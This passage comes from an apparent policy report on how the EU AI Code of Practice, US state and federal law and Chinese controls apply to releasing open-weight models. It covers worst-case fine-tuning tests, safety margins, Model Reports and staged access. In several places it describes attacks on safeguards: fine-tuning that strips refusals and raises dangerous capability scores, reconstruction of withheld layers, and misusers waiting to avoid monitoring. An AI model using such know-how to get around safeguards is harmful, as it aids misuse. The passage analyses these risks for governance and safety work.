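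Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques that keep the risk of missing an ability low. The appendix gives fine-tuning as one example, alongside better tools, better prompts and more computing power per question, but the chapter never explicitly requires it. However, testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the developer's scenarios, and an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune them. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore struggle to justify skipping worst-case fine-tuning.

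The developer writes the scenario that determines how hard the testers have to try. If Model A's developer assumes only amateurs with a rented computer, removing the refusals might be enough, and the result would be 50. If it assumes an expert group with millions of dollars, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, it has to train the model in biology, and the result is 58. The chapter says developers must protect unreleased weights from theft by at least a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, but it sets no equivalent minimum for attackers who fine-tune.

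Other provisions make it harder to rely on a score that understates a model's capabilities. Under Appendix 3.4, testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who check whether refusals have artificially lowered the results. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. The glossary's definition of "model" also covers versions with few or no safeguards, so Model A's developer can't base its decision on the score of 20.

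Finally, the developer estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be (Measure 3.4). It may express the estimate as a probability distribution or in a word such as "moderate". Inferring the chance of an attack from a test score still requires judgement.

### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability for each of the four compulsory risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and apply a safety margin. The margin must account for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. All three are more serious for a model that anyone can retrain, so open weights should need a wider margin than the same model behind a filter, although the chapter gives no figure.

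Model A's developer has set the tier at 70 and the margin at 10, so the limit is 60. The worst-case score plus the error is 62, so under Measure 4.2 the developer may not go ahead. It must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. For example, it could host the model behind a filter or train a new version on data without the hazardous documents. The measure also includes withdrawing or recalling a model, but that would achieve little once people have copies of the weights.

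Measure 4.2 also applies when a risk is acceptable today but the developer can reasonably foresee that it soon won't be. Before proceeding, the developer must ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". A developer that hosts its model can meet this requirement by updating the filters. An open-weight developer can't change the copies after release, so it has to be confident on launch day that better tools and cheaper fine-tuning won't make the risks unacceptable. Read strictly, this may be the hardest provision in the chapter for an open-weight developer to satisfy.

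A rule that mainly compares a model's risk with that of existing models, like the one Thinking Machines applied to Inkling, doesn't fit these measures well. For the four compulsory risks, a signatory must define capability tiers and explain why the risk itself is acceptable, and showing that a similar model exists elsewhere does neither. Marginal risk can still influence the risk estimate, because the developer may consider information about other models on the market in its analysis (Measure 3.1).

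Model A would pass if its developer cut the margin from 10 points to 7, which would raise the limit to 63. The chapter doesn't forbid changing the limit after a bad result, but the developer would first have to change its Safety and Security Framework, the standing document that contains its tiers and criteria. The developer must complete its first Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch, which will often be before the final tests. After that, it must record the date and reason for every change and send the AI Office the new version, unredacted, within five business days.

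The people who make the decision still work for the developer. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk into four roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can satisfy the measure by, among other things, giving the monitoring role to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The head of research or product can still own the risk and manage it day to day.

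### How the form of release counts

Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the developer plans to release the model, and Measure 5.1 lists fine-tuning attacks among the pressures they may have to withstand. The developer must also test the safeguards under such pressure, and the more its decision depends on them, the more thorough the testing must be (Appendix 3.3). Model A's refusals fail this requirement, since removing them raises the score from 20 to 50. The developer could try to build refusals that survive fine-tuning, but fine-tuning has broken even the best published methods. It could make a sounder case for release by showing what the model can't do even after fine-tuning, without relying on refusals.

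Measure 5.1's examples of safeguards include filtering training data and filtering users' requests, though only data filtering reliably helps after the weights have been downloaded. Another example is staged access, which can include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A signatory can therefore count a delay in publishing the weights as a safeguard.

The delay protects people only until the weights are released, so the developer can't reuse its first assessment unchanged. Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its assessment when the circumstances that affect a model's risk change materially, and Appendix 1.3 includes the release strategy among those circumstances. The developer must complete the update before making any such change deliberately. On a natural reading, this covers publishing the weights of a model that was previously only hosted.

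Commitment 6 requires the developer to guard a model's weights against theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. A model is exempt even before then if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model. Model A scores 58 and the best downloadable model scores 56, so Model A's developer probably can't use the exemption.

Worst-case fine-tuning complicates this because it produces a second set of weights that is more dangerous than the set the developer plans to publish. The text has no separate provision for this case. But the signatories agree to interpret the chapter according to its purpose, and ending protection of the dangerous version when the ordinary version is released would make little sense.

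### Comparing the model with one already cleared

A developer can reduce its workload by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for the reference:

- It was on the market before the Code was published, or it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
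- There is no other reasonable ground to think its risk unacceptable.

The chairs' statement lists o3 among the advanced models on the EU market when the Code came out, so o3 meets the date condition, and OpenAI knows its own model. But a release date isn't evidence of safety, and a model can meet the date condition without any assessment under the Code, so the evidence of safety has to come mainly from the third condition.

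The candidate model must then score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, or know of any difference between the two models' abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

Model A passed the simple reference rule described earlier because it scored 58 and the hosted model that reviewers had cleared scored 61, but it would probably fail under the Code. The hosted model has filters and Model A won't, so their safeguards differ. Publishing the weights also creates a new scenario, in which an attacker retrains the model on a private computer. Finally, Appendix 2.2 requires the developer to allow a sufficiently wide margin for uncertainty, and the 3-point gap is smaller than the combined error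 of about 5.7 points.

An older open-weight model would make a better reference. But if it comes from a competitor, the developer can download the weights and may still know little about the training data. The appendix presumes sufficient knowledge only where the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment. It is also somewhat unclear how thoroughly the developer must test, since Appendix 2.2 refers to "light-weight" benchmarks. The developer must run them under Measure 3.2, though, so the rules on elicitation apply, and quick tests of the unmodified model would be a weak basis for an open release.

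The status removes the need for outside evaluators, six-monthly reports and a public summary. It may also bring back the small-steps problem. The developer can disregard a minor increase in ability if it doesn't materially raise the risk. A model that passes this way still goes through the full process and gets a report, so it can apparently serve as the reference for the next model. If a reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. By then, the weights may have been public for a year.

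### What the Model Report contains and when it is due

The Model Report is the document in which the developer tells the AI Office how it assessed the model and why it went ahead. Its contents follow Measures 7.1 to 7.5:

- 7.1, the model: its design and training, its expected uses, the versions on offer, and the behaviour the developer intends, including topics it should refuse.
- 7.2, the reasons for proceeding: why the risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, what would undermine this reasoning, and who influenced the decision.
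- 7.3, the evidence: the risk scenarios and estimates, all relevant test results and methods, the safeguards and their limits, and plans for the next six months.
- 7.4, outside reports: what independent evaluators and security reviewers found, or why no evaluator took part.
- 7.5, wider changes: anything about the model that alters the general risk landscape, such as a much more efficient training technique.

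The report has no separate heading for worst-case fine-tuning, so the developer would have to divide the results of such a study among several of these measures.

| Part of the fine-tuning study | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The attacker the testers imagined | Risk scenarios and modelling (2.2, 3.3), described under 7.3 |
| Training method, tools and computing budget | Elicitation and resources, under 7.3 |
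| Scores for each version, next to human scores | Test results, under 7.3 |
| Examples of the model's answers | At least five random samples per relevant test, under 7.3 |
| The gap between the shipped and the fully elicited model | Comparison of risk with and without safeguards, under 7.3 |
| Evidence that training removes the refusals | Limits of the safeguards, under 7.3 |
| What a better-funded team might have found | Safety margin (4.1), explained under 7.2 |
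| A future result that would overturn the decision | Conditions under which the justification fails, under 7.2 |
| Comparison with an older model | Proof that it meets Appendix 2, under 7.3 |

Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines published what result would have stopped its launch. The Code would fill this gap by requiring a signatory to tell the AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which its case no longer holds. Because the signatory's tiers must be measurable, the regulator should be able to see how close the model came to those conditions. This would partly answer METR's complaint about secret thresholds, though only the regulator would see them.

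The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, but the chapter doesn't require it to wait for a reply. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding (7.2) and the wider changes (7.5) without delay. Those three weeks make little difference for a hosted model, but people could copy an open-weight model thousands of times before the AI Office sees any fine-tuning scores.

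Afterwards, the developer updates the report whenever something seriously weakens the report's reasoning, such as a new fine-tuning method that brings out much more ability in the model. It also normally sends an update every six months for its most capable models. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail, which is fair to them but doesn't make their weights less dangerous.

### What outsiders test and what the public sees

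Independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk before release, unless the model has "similarly safe or safer" status or the developer has looked early and found nobody qualified (Appendix 3.5). In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty. Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and have the same kind of access and resources as the internal team, including access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. METR's review of gpt-oss would probably not have met this requirement on its own, because METR critiqued OpenAI's method without evaluating the model, but SecureBio's tests come closer.

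Outside testing continues after launch. Under Measure 3.5, the developer gives selected evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights already gives evaluators access to the released version. The developer would be wiser to share the version with the fewest safeguards privately, since attackers could use a public copy without having to remove the refusals themselves.

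The public gets much less information than the regulator. Under Measure 10.2, the developer publishes a summary of its Framework and Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The Model Report summary needs only a high-level description of the results. OpenAI published far more about gpt-oss, while Thinking Machines' few paragraphs about Inkling might almost be enough.

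The Model Report is separate from the Model Documentation Form, which belongs to the Code's Transparency chapter. The European Commission offers the form to all providers of general-purpose models as a simple way to meet their documentation duties under Article 53 of the Act. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, lists three measures in that chapter: keeping the documentation up to date, passing on relevant information, and ensuring its quality and security. The documentation describes the model and how its developer built it, including the architecture, training data and energy use. The authorities see their part on request, and companies that build on the model get a separate part. A developer could complete all of it accurately without mentioning whether an attacker could train the model to help with a biological weapon, a finding that goes in the Model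 Report.

### How open-weight developers compare with the Code

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses public documents to compare eight developers' testing with Appendix 3.2. It includes three open-weight models: Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.6. Its companion, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), makes the same kind of comparison for the rules on go/no-go decisions. It lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek has since published its policy, and Z.AI has co-written guidance.

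A developer without a framework can start from a template that METR (2025) released into the public domain. The template follows the Code's structure and has sections on accepting risk and on "similarly safe or safer" models. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its existing safety work aligns with the Code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

The published material on gpt-oss is a useful guide to what a Model Report on an open-weight model might look like. However, it lacks the parts that connect the scores to the release: a measurable tier, a stated safety margin and the conditions that would reverse the decision.

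### Should developers set their own limits?

Critics object that the developer chooses both the limit and the evidence of having stayed below it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code lets providers decide what counts as relevant and how much to justify. One of her examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model. OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have helped even when it refused. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but the company presented it as part of the method rather than as a judgement about which error to prefer. For an open-weight model, counting refusals this way would also be incomplete, because it can't show what further training would add.

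GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report, finds that providers' biological tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ so much. Its nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps an attacker, and capability thresholds tied to specified responses. For open-weight models, one such response could be to keep the weights private above a certain score. Petropoulos and colleagues complain that open releases have no shared standards. The Code does give its signatories a shared procedure, but each can still arrive at a different limit.

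There is a good case for leaving the limits flexible. Tests can quickly stop being useful as models improve. OpenAI's o3 beat experts on most of the company's earlier biology tests, so a legal pass mark based on them would soon have been meaningless or would have blocked nearly everything. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, a standard that rises as researchers find better ways to fine-tune. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes it as a powerful incentive for safer practice that developers can measure. Martino Lena herself thinks it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards. She proposes a public list, owned by the regulator, of the points where developers make such judgements, so that the AI Office can compare and challenge their choices.

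Confidentiality also lets a developer show a regulator dangerous answers and training recipes that it could never publish, and the AI Office gets the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. But it also means that fewer people can look for mistakes, as critics did after OpenAI published its gpt-oss scores. Under the Code, that work falls mostly to the AI Office and the selected evaluators. In 2025, the chapter's chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that it lacked the staff to follow developments at the frontier. The office has at least begun requesting information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that its first letters, sent on 24 August 2026, included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

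Flexible risk tiers seem defensible on balance, because nobody yet knows where the right limit is. Flexibility about the attacker and the deadline is harder to defend when the release is irreversible. The Code already defines the least capable thief that developers must guard against, and it could similarly define the least capable fine-tuner they must test for, by budget, time and skill. It could also require the complete Model Report some weeks before anyone can download the weights. Neither change would require a pass mark. The chairs have recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and the Commission could make both changes then.

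## Can a government stop or reverse an open-weight release?

A developer that follows the EU Code can submit its Model Report and publish the weights on the same day, without waiting for a reply. A government's ability to overrule that decision depends on its laws, whether it can enforce them against the developer, and above all timing. Officials in the EU, the United States and China all have some way to pressure a developer that still holds the only copy of its weights. Once the weights are public, officials can punish the developer or make it stop offering the model, but they can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

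### What the EU's AI Office can do, and when

During the first year of the AI Act's duties for model developers, the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still prefers them. Since 2 August 2026, it has also had enforcement powers, which Cornelißen (2026) lists by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. These powers are much more useful before a release than after it.

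| Power | Before the weights are public | After copies have spread |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | Officials can see the fine-tuning scores while the plan can still change | Officials can establish whether the developer broke the rules |
| Evaluate the model and demand access (Article 92) | Officials or their experts can fine-tune the model themselves | Anyone can test the public weights, but officials still need this power to get unpublished versions |
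| Require measures (Article 93) | The developer may have to reduce the risk or keep the weights private | The developer may have to take down its own copies and stop hosting the model |
| Impose fines (Article 101) | The threat gives the developer a reason to cooperate | The fine punishes the developer and may deter its next risky release |

A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which would be 30% of annual turnover for a start-up with €50 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving an incomplete or misleading answer or for refusing access to a model. If officials asked for all test results, a developer that left out a bad fine-tuning score could be fined even if nobody ever misused the model.

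It is less clear how early the AI Office can step in. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the duties also start when the developer places the model on the EU market. Officials may hear about a model early through the duty to notify the Commission, but it is much less certain that they could order the developer to keep it private.

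They would have a stronger case if the developer offered a hosted version in the EU first. The model would then already be on the market, and the AI Office could examine it and restrict publication of the weights. Moonshot AI followed this order with Kimi K3. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the company launched the model on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. That left eleven days, less than the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most evaluations. The AI Office couldn't have used its powers in this case anyway, because they began six days after the upload.

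An order under Article 93 would also take time, because the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the developer first. During that dialogue, the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The developer could promise to delay releasing the weights until further tests are complete, which might be easier to obtain than a formal ban.

In September 2026, a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall order for an open-weight model would bind the developer and might lead European businesses to stop using the model, but an attacker with a private copy could ignore the order. The Commission may also struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer that has no office, customers or assets in the EU.

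The AI Office's staffing limits what it can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office does have support from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel, which an employee could use to report that a company had hidden a worrying result. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would let officials see results much earlier than a launch-day report does.

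### The first information requests

The AI Office started with the mildest of its powers, requesting information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, the first dated 24 August 2026. Not all of them received questions about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the figure of more than 30 refers to questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had also received requests, but did not name them.

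No public source therefore confirms that any request concerned an open-weight model, though some probably did. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office, and several leading developers in Asia publish their weights. Euractiv asked Meta and Mistral, which have both published open-weight models, whether the Commission had contacted them, and neither replied immediately.

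The safety questions Virkkunen described would suit closed models better than open-weight ones. She said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. A developer that plans to publish its weights has little reason to fear theft after launch, and it can't monitor private copies. The question about outside evaluators is the most relevant, because the answer could show whether independent evaluators had tried to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks.

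The Commission's later questions also concerned closed models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments afterwards. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urged the EU to go further and, if necessary, impose fines and remove models from the market. The groups also wanted officials to be able to check evaluation results themselves, since the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare.

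### Developers that did and did not sign the Code

The Commission says most relevant providers have signed the Code. Its first list of signatories, in August 2025, included several companies that publish open weights, such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Their absence is a serious gap for open-weight models, because Chinese companies now publish the strongest ones.

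A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's guidelines for providers suggest that a company that doesn't sign compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. They also warn that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

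Although non-signatories have more freedom in how they test, they would find it about as hard as signatories to justify skipping worst-case fine-tuning. But the Act doesn't mention fine-tuning, so the Commission would have to argue that adversarial testing includes it.

Developers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's original R1 and Meta's Llama 4, but not to gpt-oss, which came out just after the cut-off.

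### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

Under EU law, someone who fine-tunes a released model becomes the provider of the new version only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Anyone who exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, assess the new version and reduce its risks.

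Model A, from the earlier invented example, took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Someone modifying it would have to use more than a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations, to become the provider of the new version. That is about as much as developing another leading model takes, and removing the refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Even the group OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with millions of dollars to spend, could probably pay for far less than a third of the training compute of a model that cost hundreds of millions to develop.

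The rule protects hobbyists and small companies from duties they couldn't meet. It could also exempt the biology start-up in METR's example, even if the start-up's training greatly improved the model's laboratory skills. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses a modified model in an attack.

### American state laws

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. The dates and duties here come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

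| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

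None of these laws requires developers to ask permission before publishing weights, and none explicitly requires worst-case fine-tuning. They mainly require companies to disclose what they do. Huxiu notes that California counts further training toward a model's total computing power, and that the Illinois law covers development as well as deployment. But the core disclosure duties begin when the developer deploys the model.

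The laws can still make a company's own promises partly enforceable. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a company could face a penalty if it promised to test every open-weight model by fine-tuning it before release and then didn't. A company that never made this promise would not be penalized for skipping the test. The fines are also small compared with the cost of a leading model. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company with a dangerous model could fall outside the law.

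Illinois's auditors could uncover a missing or badly run test that the public would otherwise never hear about. But an annual audit doesn't have to come before each release, so an auditor might read the fine-tuning results months after people had downloaded the weights.

### What Washington can do

Federal policy has generally favoured open weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish their models' weights but left the decision to them. The government has since become more willing to intervene on national security grounds. Baker McKenzie's *A Shifting AI Policy Landscape* describes a move from voluntary oversight of AI models to mandatory oversight under export controls and other rules.

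The clearest example involved closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. The government could withdraw and restore the models because the weights had stayed on servers under Anthropic's control.

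Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The order's legal basis was shaky because it was unclear whether someone who sends a question to a hosted model and reads the answer has received an export. The user never sees the weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

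The export rules cover a model's weights more clearly than its answers. According to the essay, giving a foreigner access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology. Commerce might therefore have a stronger case for ordering an American developer not to upload its weights than it had for restricting Fable. But the rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which would probably protect anyone who shared the weights after publication. It is less clear how the rules apply to the first upload. The developer could argue that free publication takes the weights outside the rules, while Commerce could argue that the developer needs a licence until the weights are public. The Fable order didn't settle this, since Anthropic was not planning to publish anything.

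No rule specifically covers weights, though one would have been clearer. According to Cheung and Wang, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion framework of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights. They are right about standing rules and about weights already online, but they may underestimate what officials could attempt with a letter to an American company.

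Such a letter would have little influence on Moonshot or DeepSeek. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026, people in Washington were discussing labels showing where a model came from and bans on open-weight models from particular countries. A ban could keep a Chinese model out of American offices, but it would do little to stop a criminal from downloading it.

Congress may yet create stronger powers. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the bill would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A company that left a violation uncorrected for 60 days could owe $15 million, far more than New York's fine for a first offence. If the bill does not pass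 before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' victory in November's elections, which voter surveys linked partly to worries about AI, may improve its chances.

### CAISI can test a model but can't block it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, is also part of the Commerce Department. The department set it up in its current form in 2025 to work with companies through voluntary agreements. The center doesn't license models, and a poor test result doesn't by itself stop a launch. An agreement can give its staff early access to a closed or unreleased model, but a developer that declines can usually withhold the weights until release.

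CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that is available online. It examined the hosted version of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July 2026, and Moonshot published the weights regardless. CAISI can still use such tests to warn defenders about a new ability and correct a developer's overly reassuring account. It could also pass its findings to colleagues in the Commerce Department who handle export controls. If the model came from an American company, those officials might be able to act before the weights are uploaded, though the legal basis is uncertain, as described above.

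### China's controls on releasing weights

China matters more than any other country for stopping the strongest open-weight models, because so many of their developers are there. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, by law or other means. As of August 2026, the government had allowed every major release, which suggests that officials considered the risks acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention and customers abroad. Chinese officials may also expect American developers, who are several months ahead, to run into new dangers first.

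Chinese legal scholars had meanwhile proposed stricter controls for more capable models. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme from Chen Bing of Nankai University in which developers would file ordinary open models with a regulator, while frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle keep the most sensitive models closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed banning the release of any weights that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Such a ban would make worst-case testing almost unavoidable.

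In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed formal export controls on a catalogue of 23 AI technologies, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The catalogue would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Until it is final, companies must register certain exports in advance. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

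According to the same account, the proposed restrictions would cover transferring a Chinese model's underlying technology or deploying it on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. This is a more sensible way to control a model's spread than Commerce's June restriction on foreigners' access to hosted models, because only a transfer of weights is permanent.

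The published accounts don't mention fine-tuning tests or a maximum score as a condition of registration. Beijing could use registration to examine a model's worst case before anyone downloads it, or treat it as little more than paperwork. Depending on the purpose of the controls, Chinese officials might block a model to protect a commercial lead or China's own networks, and approve another whose dangers fell mainly on people elsewhere.

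### Who can require the test, see the result and act on it?

The EU has the strongest published basis for requiring a worst-case test, but it covers only models with systemic risk and depends on interpreting a general duty to test as including worst-case tests. Other governments would have to rely on voluntary cooperation, a developer's own promises or informal pressure.

| Government | Can it require a worst-case test? | Can it see the result? | Can it act on the result before release? |
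|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably, through the general duty of adversarial testing | Yes, through the Model Report or a formal request | Yes if a hosted version is already on the EU market; otherwise doubtful |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not directly, though California can enforce a company's own promise | Only in part, through published documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | No power to forbid a release |
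| US federal government | No general power | Through voluntary agreements or CAISI's own tests | Perhaps, with an export-control letter to an American developer |
| China | No published requirement, but officials could insist | Probably, if they ask for it | Yes, for companies under its control |

The EU has the clearest right to see fine-tuning results, but it has little power over many of the companies that publish the most capable weights. China could stop those companies from publishing, but it has not committed to reviewing these results. To use the test to prevent harm, a government would need to see the result before the weights are published and have the power to delay publication.

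## What can a developer do short of refusing to release?

In most places, the law lets a developer decide how to respond to a worrying fine-tuning result. It can release the model in stages, train a less dangerous version, publish a weaker model, or attach licence terms and protective tools. For open weights, the value of these measures depends largely on how well they hold up after download. A licence restrains only people who respect it. If dangerous knowledge was left out of training, every copy lacks it until someone trains it back in.

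### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines has set out stages for widening access to a model and explained what each one is for.

| Stage | What it is meant to teach or achieve | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders send requests to a hosted model | Defenders find weaknesses, patch systems and anticipate misuse | Filters, monitoring and account bans |
| Anyone can use the hosted model under monitoring | The developer sees how people try to misuse it | The same |
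| Users fine-tune the model on the provider's servers, with vetted defenders among them | Defenders build tools that detect and block attacks | The same, but users can get more out of the model |
| Vetted safety researchers get white-box access (to the weights and internal activity) | Researchers study how the model fails and how dangerous it can become | The choice of researchers |
| Anyone can download the weights | Everyone can study and adapt the model | None |

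Thinking Machines doesn't treat these stages as a fixed sequence, and a model need not reach the last one. It cites Project Glasswing as an example of the first stage. In that project, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported in April 2026 had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. To show how fine-tuning can help defenders, Thinking Machines points to the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, an American government competition, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

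Hosted fine-tuning comes closest to showing what people will do with the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that developers using it as a step towards open release will usually not want to restrict the training data, because they want to see realistic misuse. Leaving the data unrestricted makes this stage more informative, but also riskier while it lasts. Allowing only vetted testers to train on unrestricted data would be safer, but the developer would learn less about what other people do.

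A period of monitored access in which little misuse is detected is only weak evidence that a model is safe to publish. Someone who is planning a serious attack and expects the weights to be released in a few months has good reason to wait and avoid being monitored. Monitoring is better at detecting careless and opportunistic misuse.

Other kinds of partial access are less practical. A developer could publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on a server, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than the ones that cause concern.

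Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, or which changes should pause the process. It also doesn't know how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without such criteria, a developer can easily end up releasing the weights on the planned date regardless of what anyone has learned. It could guard against this by writing down a condition for each step in advance. For example, it might open hosted fine-tuning only after two outside teams had failed to push the model past the capability threshold.

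### When a delay helps

Delay works best against hacking, because defenders can repair the flaws a model finds. Suppose a new model is good at finding a certain kind of flaw in office software. With early access to the model, the software makers need six weeks to write patches, and their customers need another six to install most of them. Waiting two weeks before publishing the weights would make hardly anyone safer, but waiting twelve would allow time to fix most of the exposed systems, and the patches would stay in place after the release.

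A rival can cut this short. If another company publishes an equally capable model in week four, attackers have the ability from then on, whatever the first developer does:

usable head start = the developer's delay or the time until a comparable model is downloadable, whichever is shorter

Early access to Inkling would have given defenders almost no head start, because Thinking Machines judged that models at least as strong in the dangerous fields were already available. Defenders also learn less from early access to a weaker open model if they can already use a stronger closed one.

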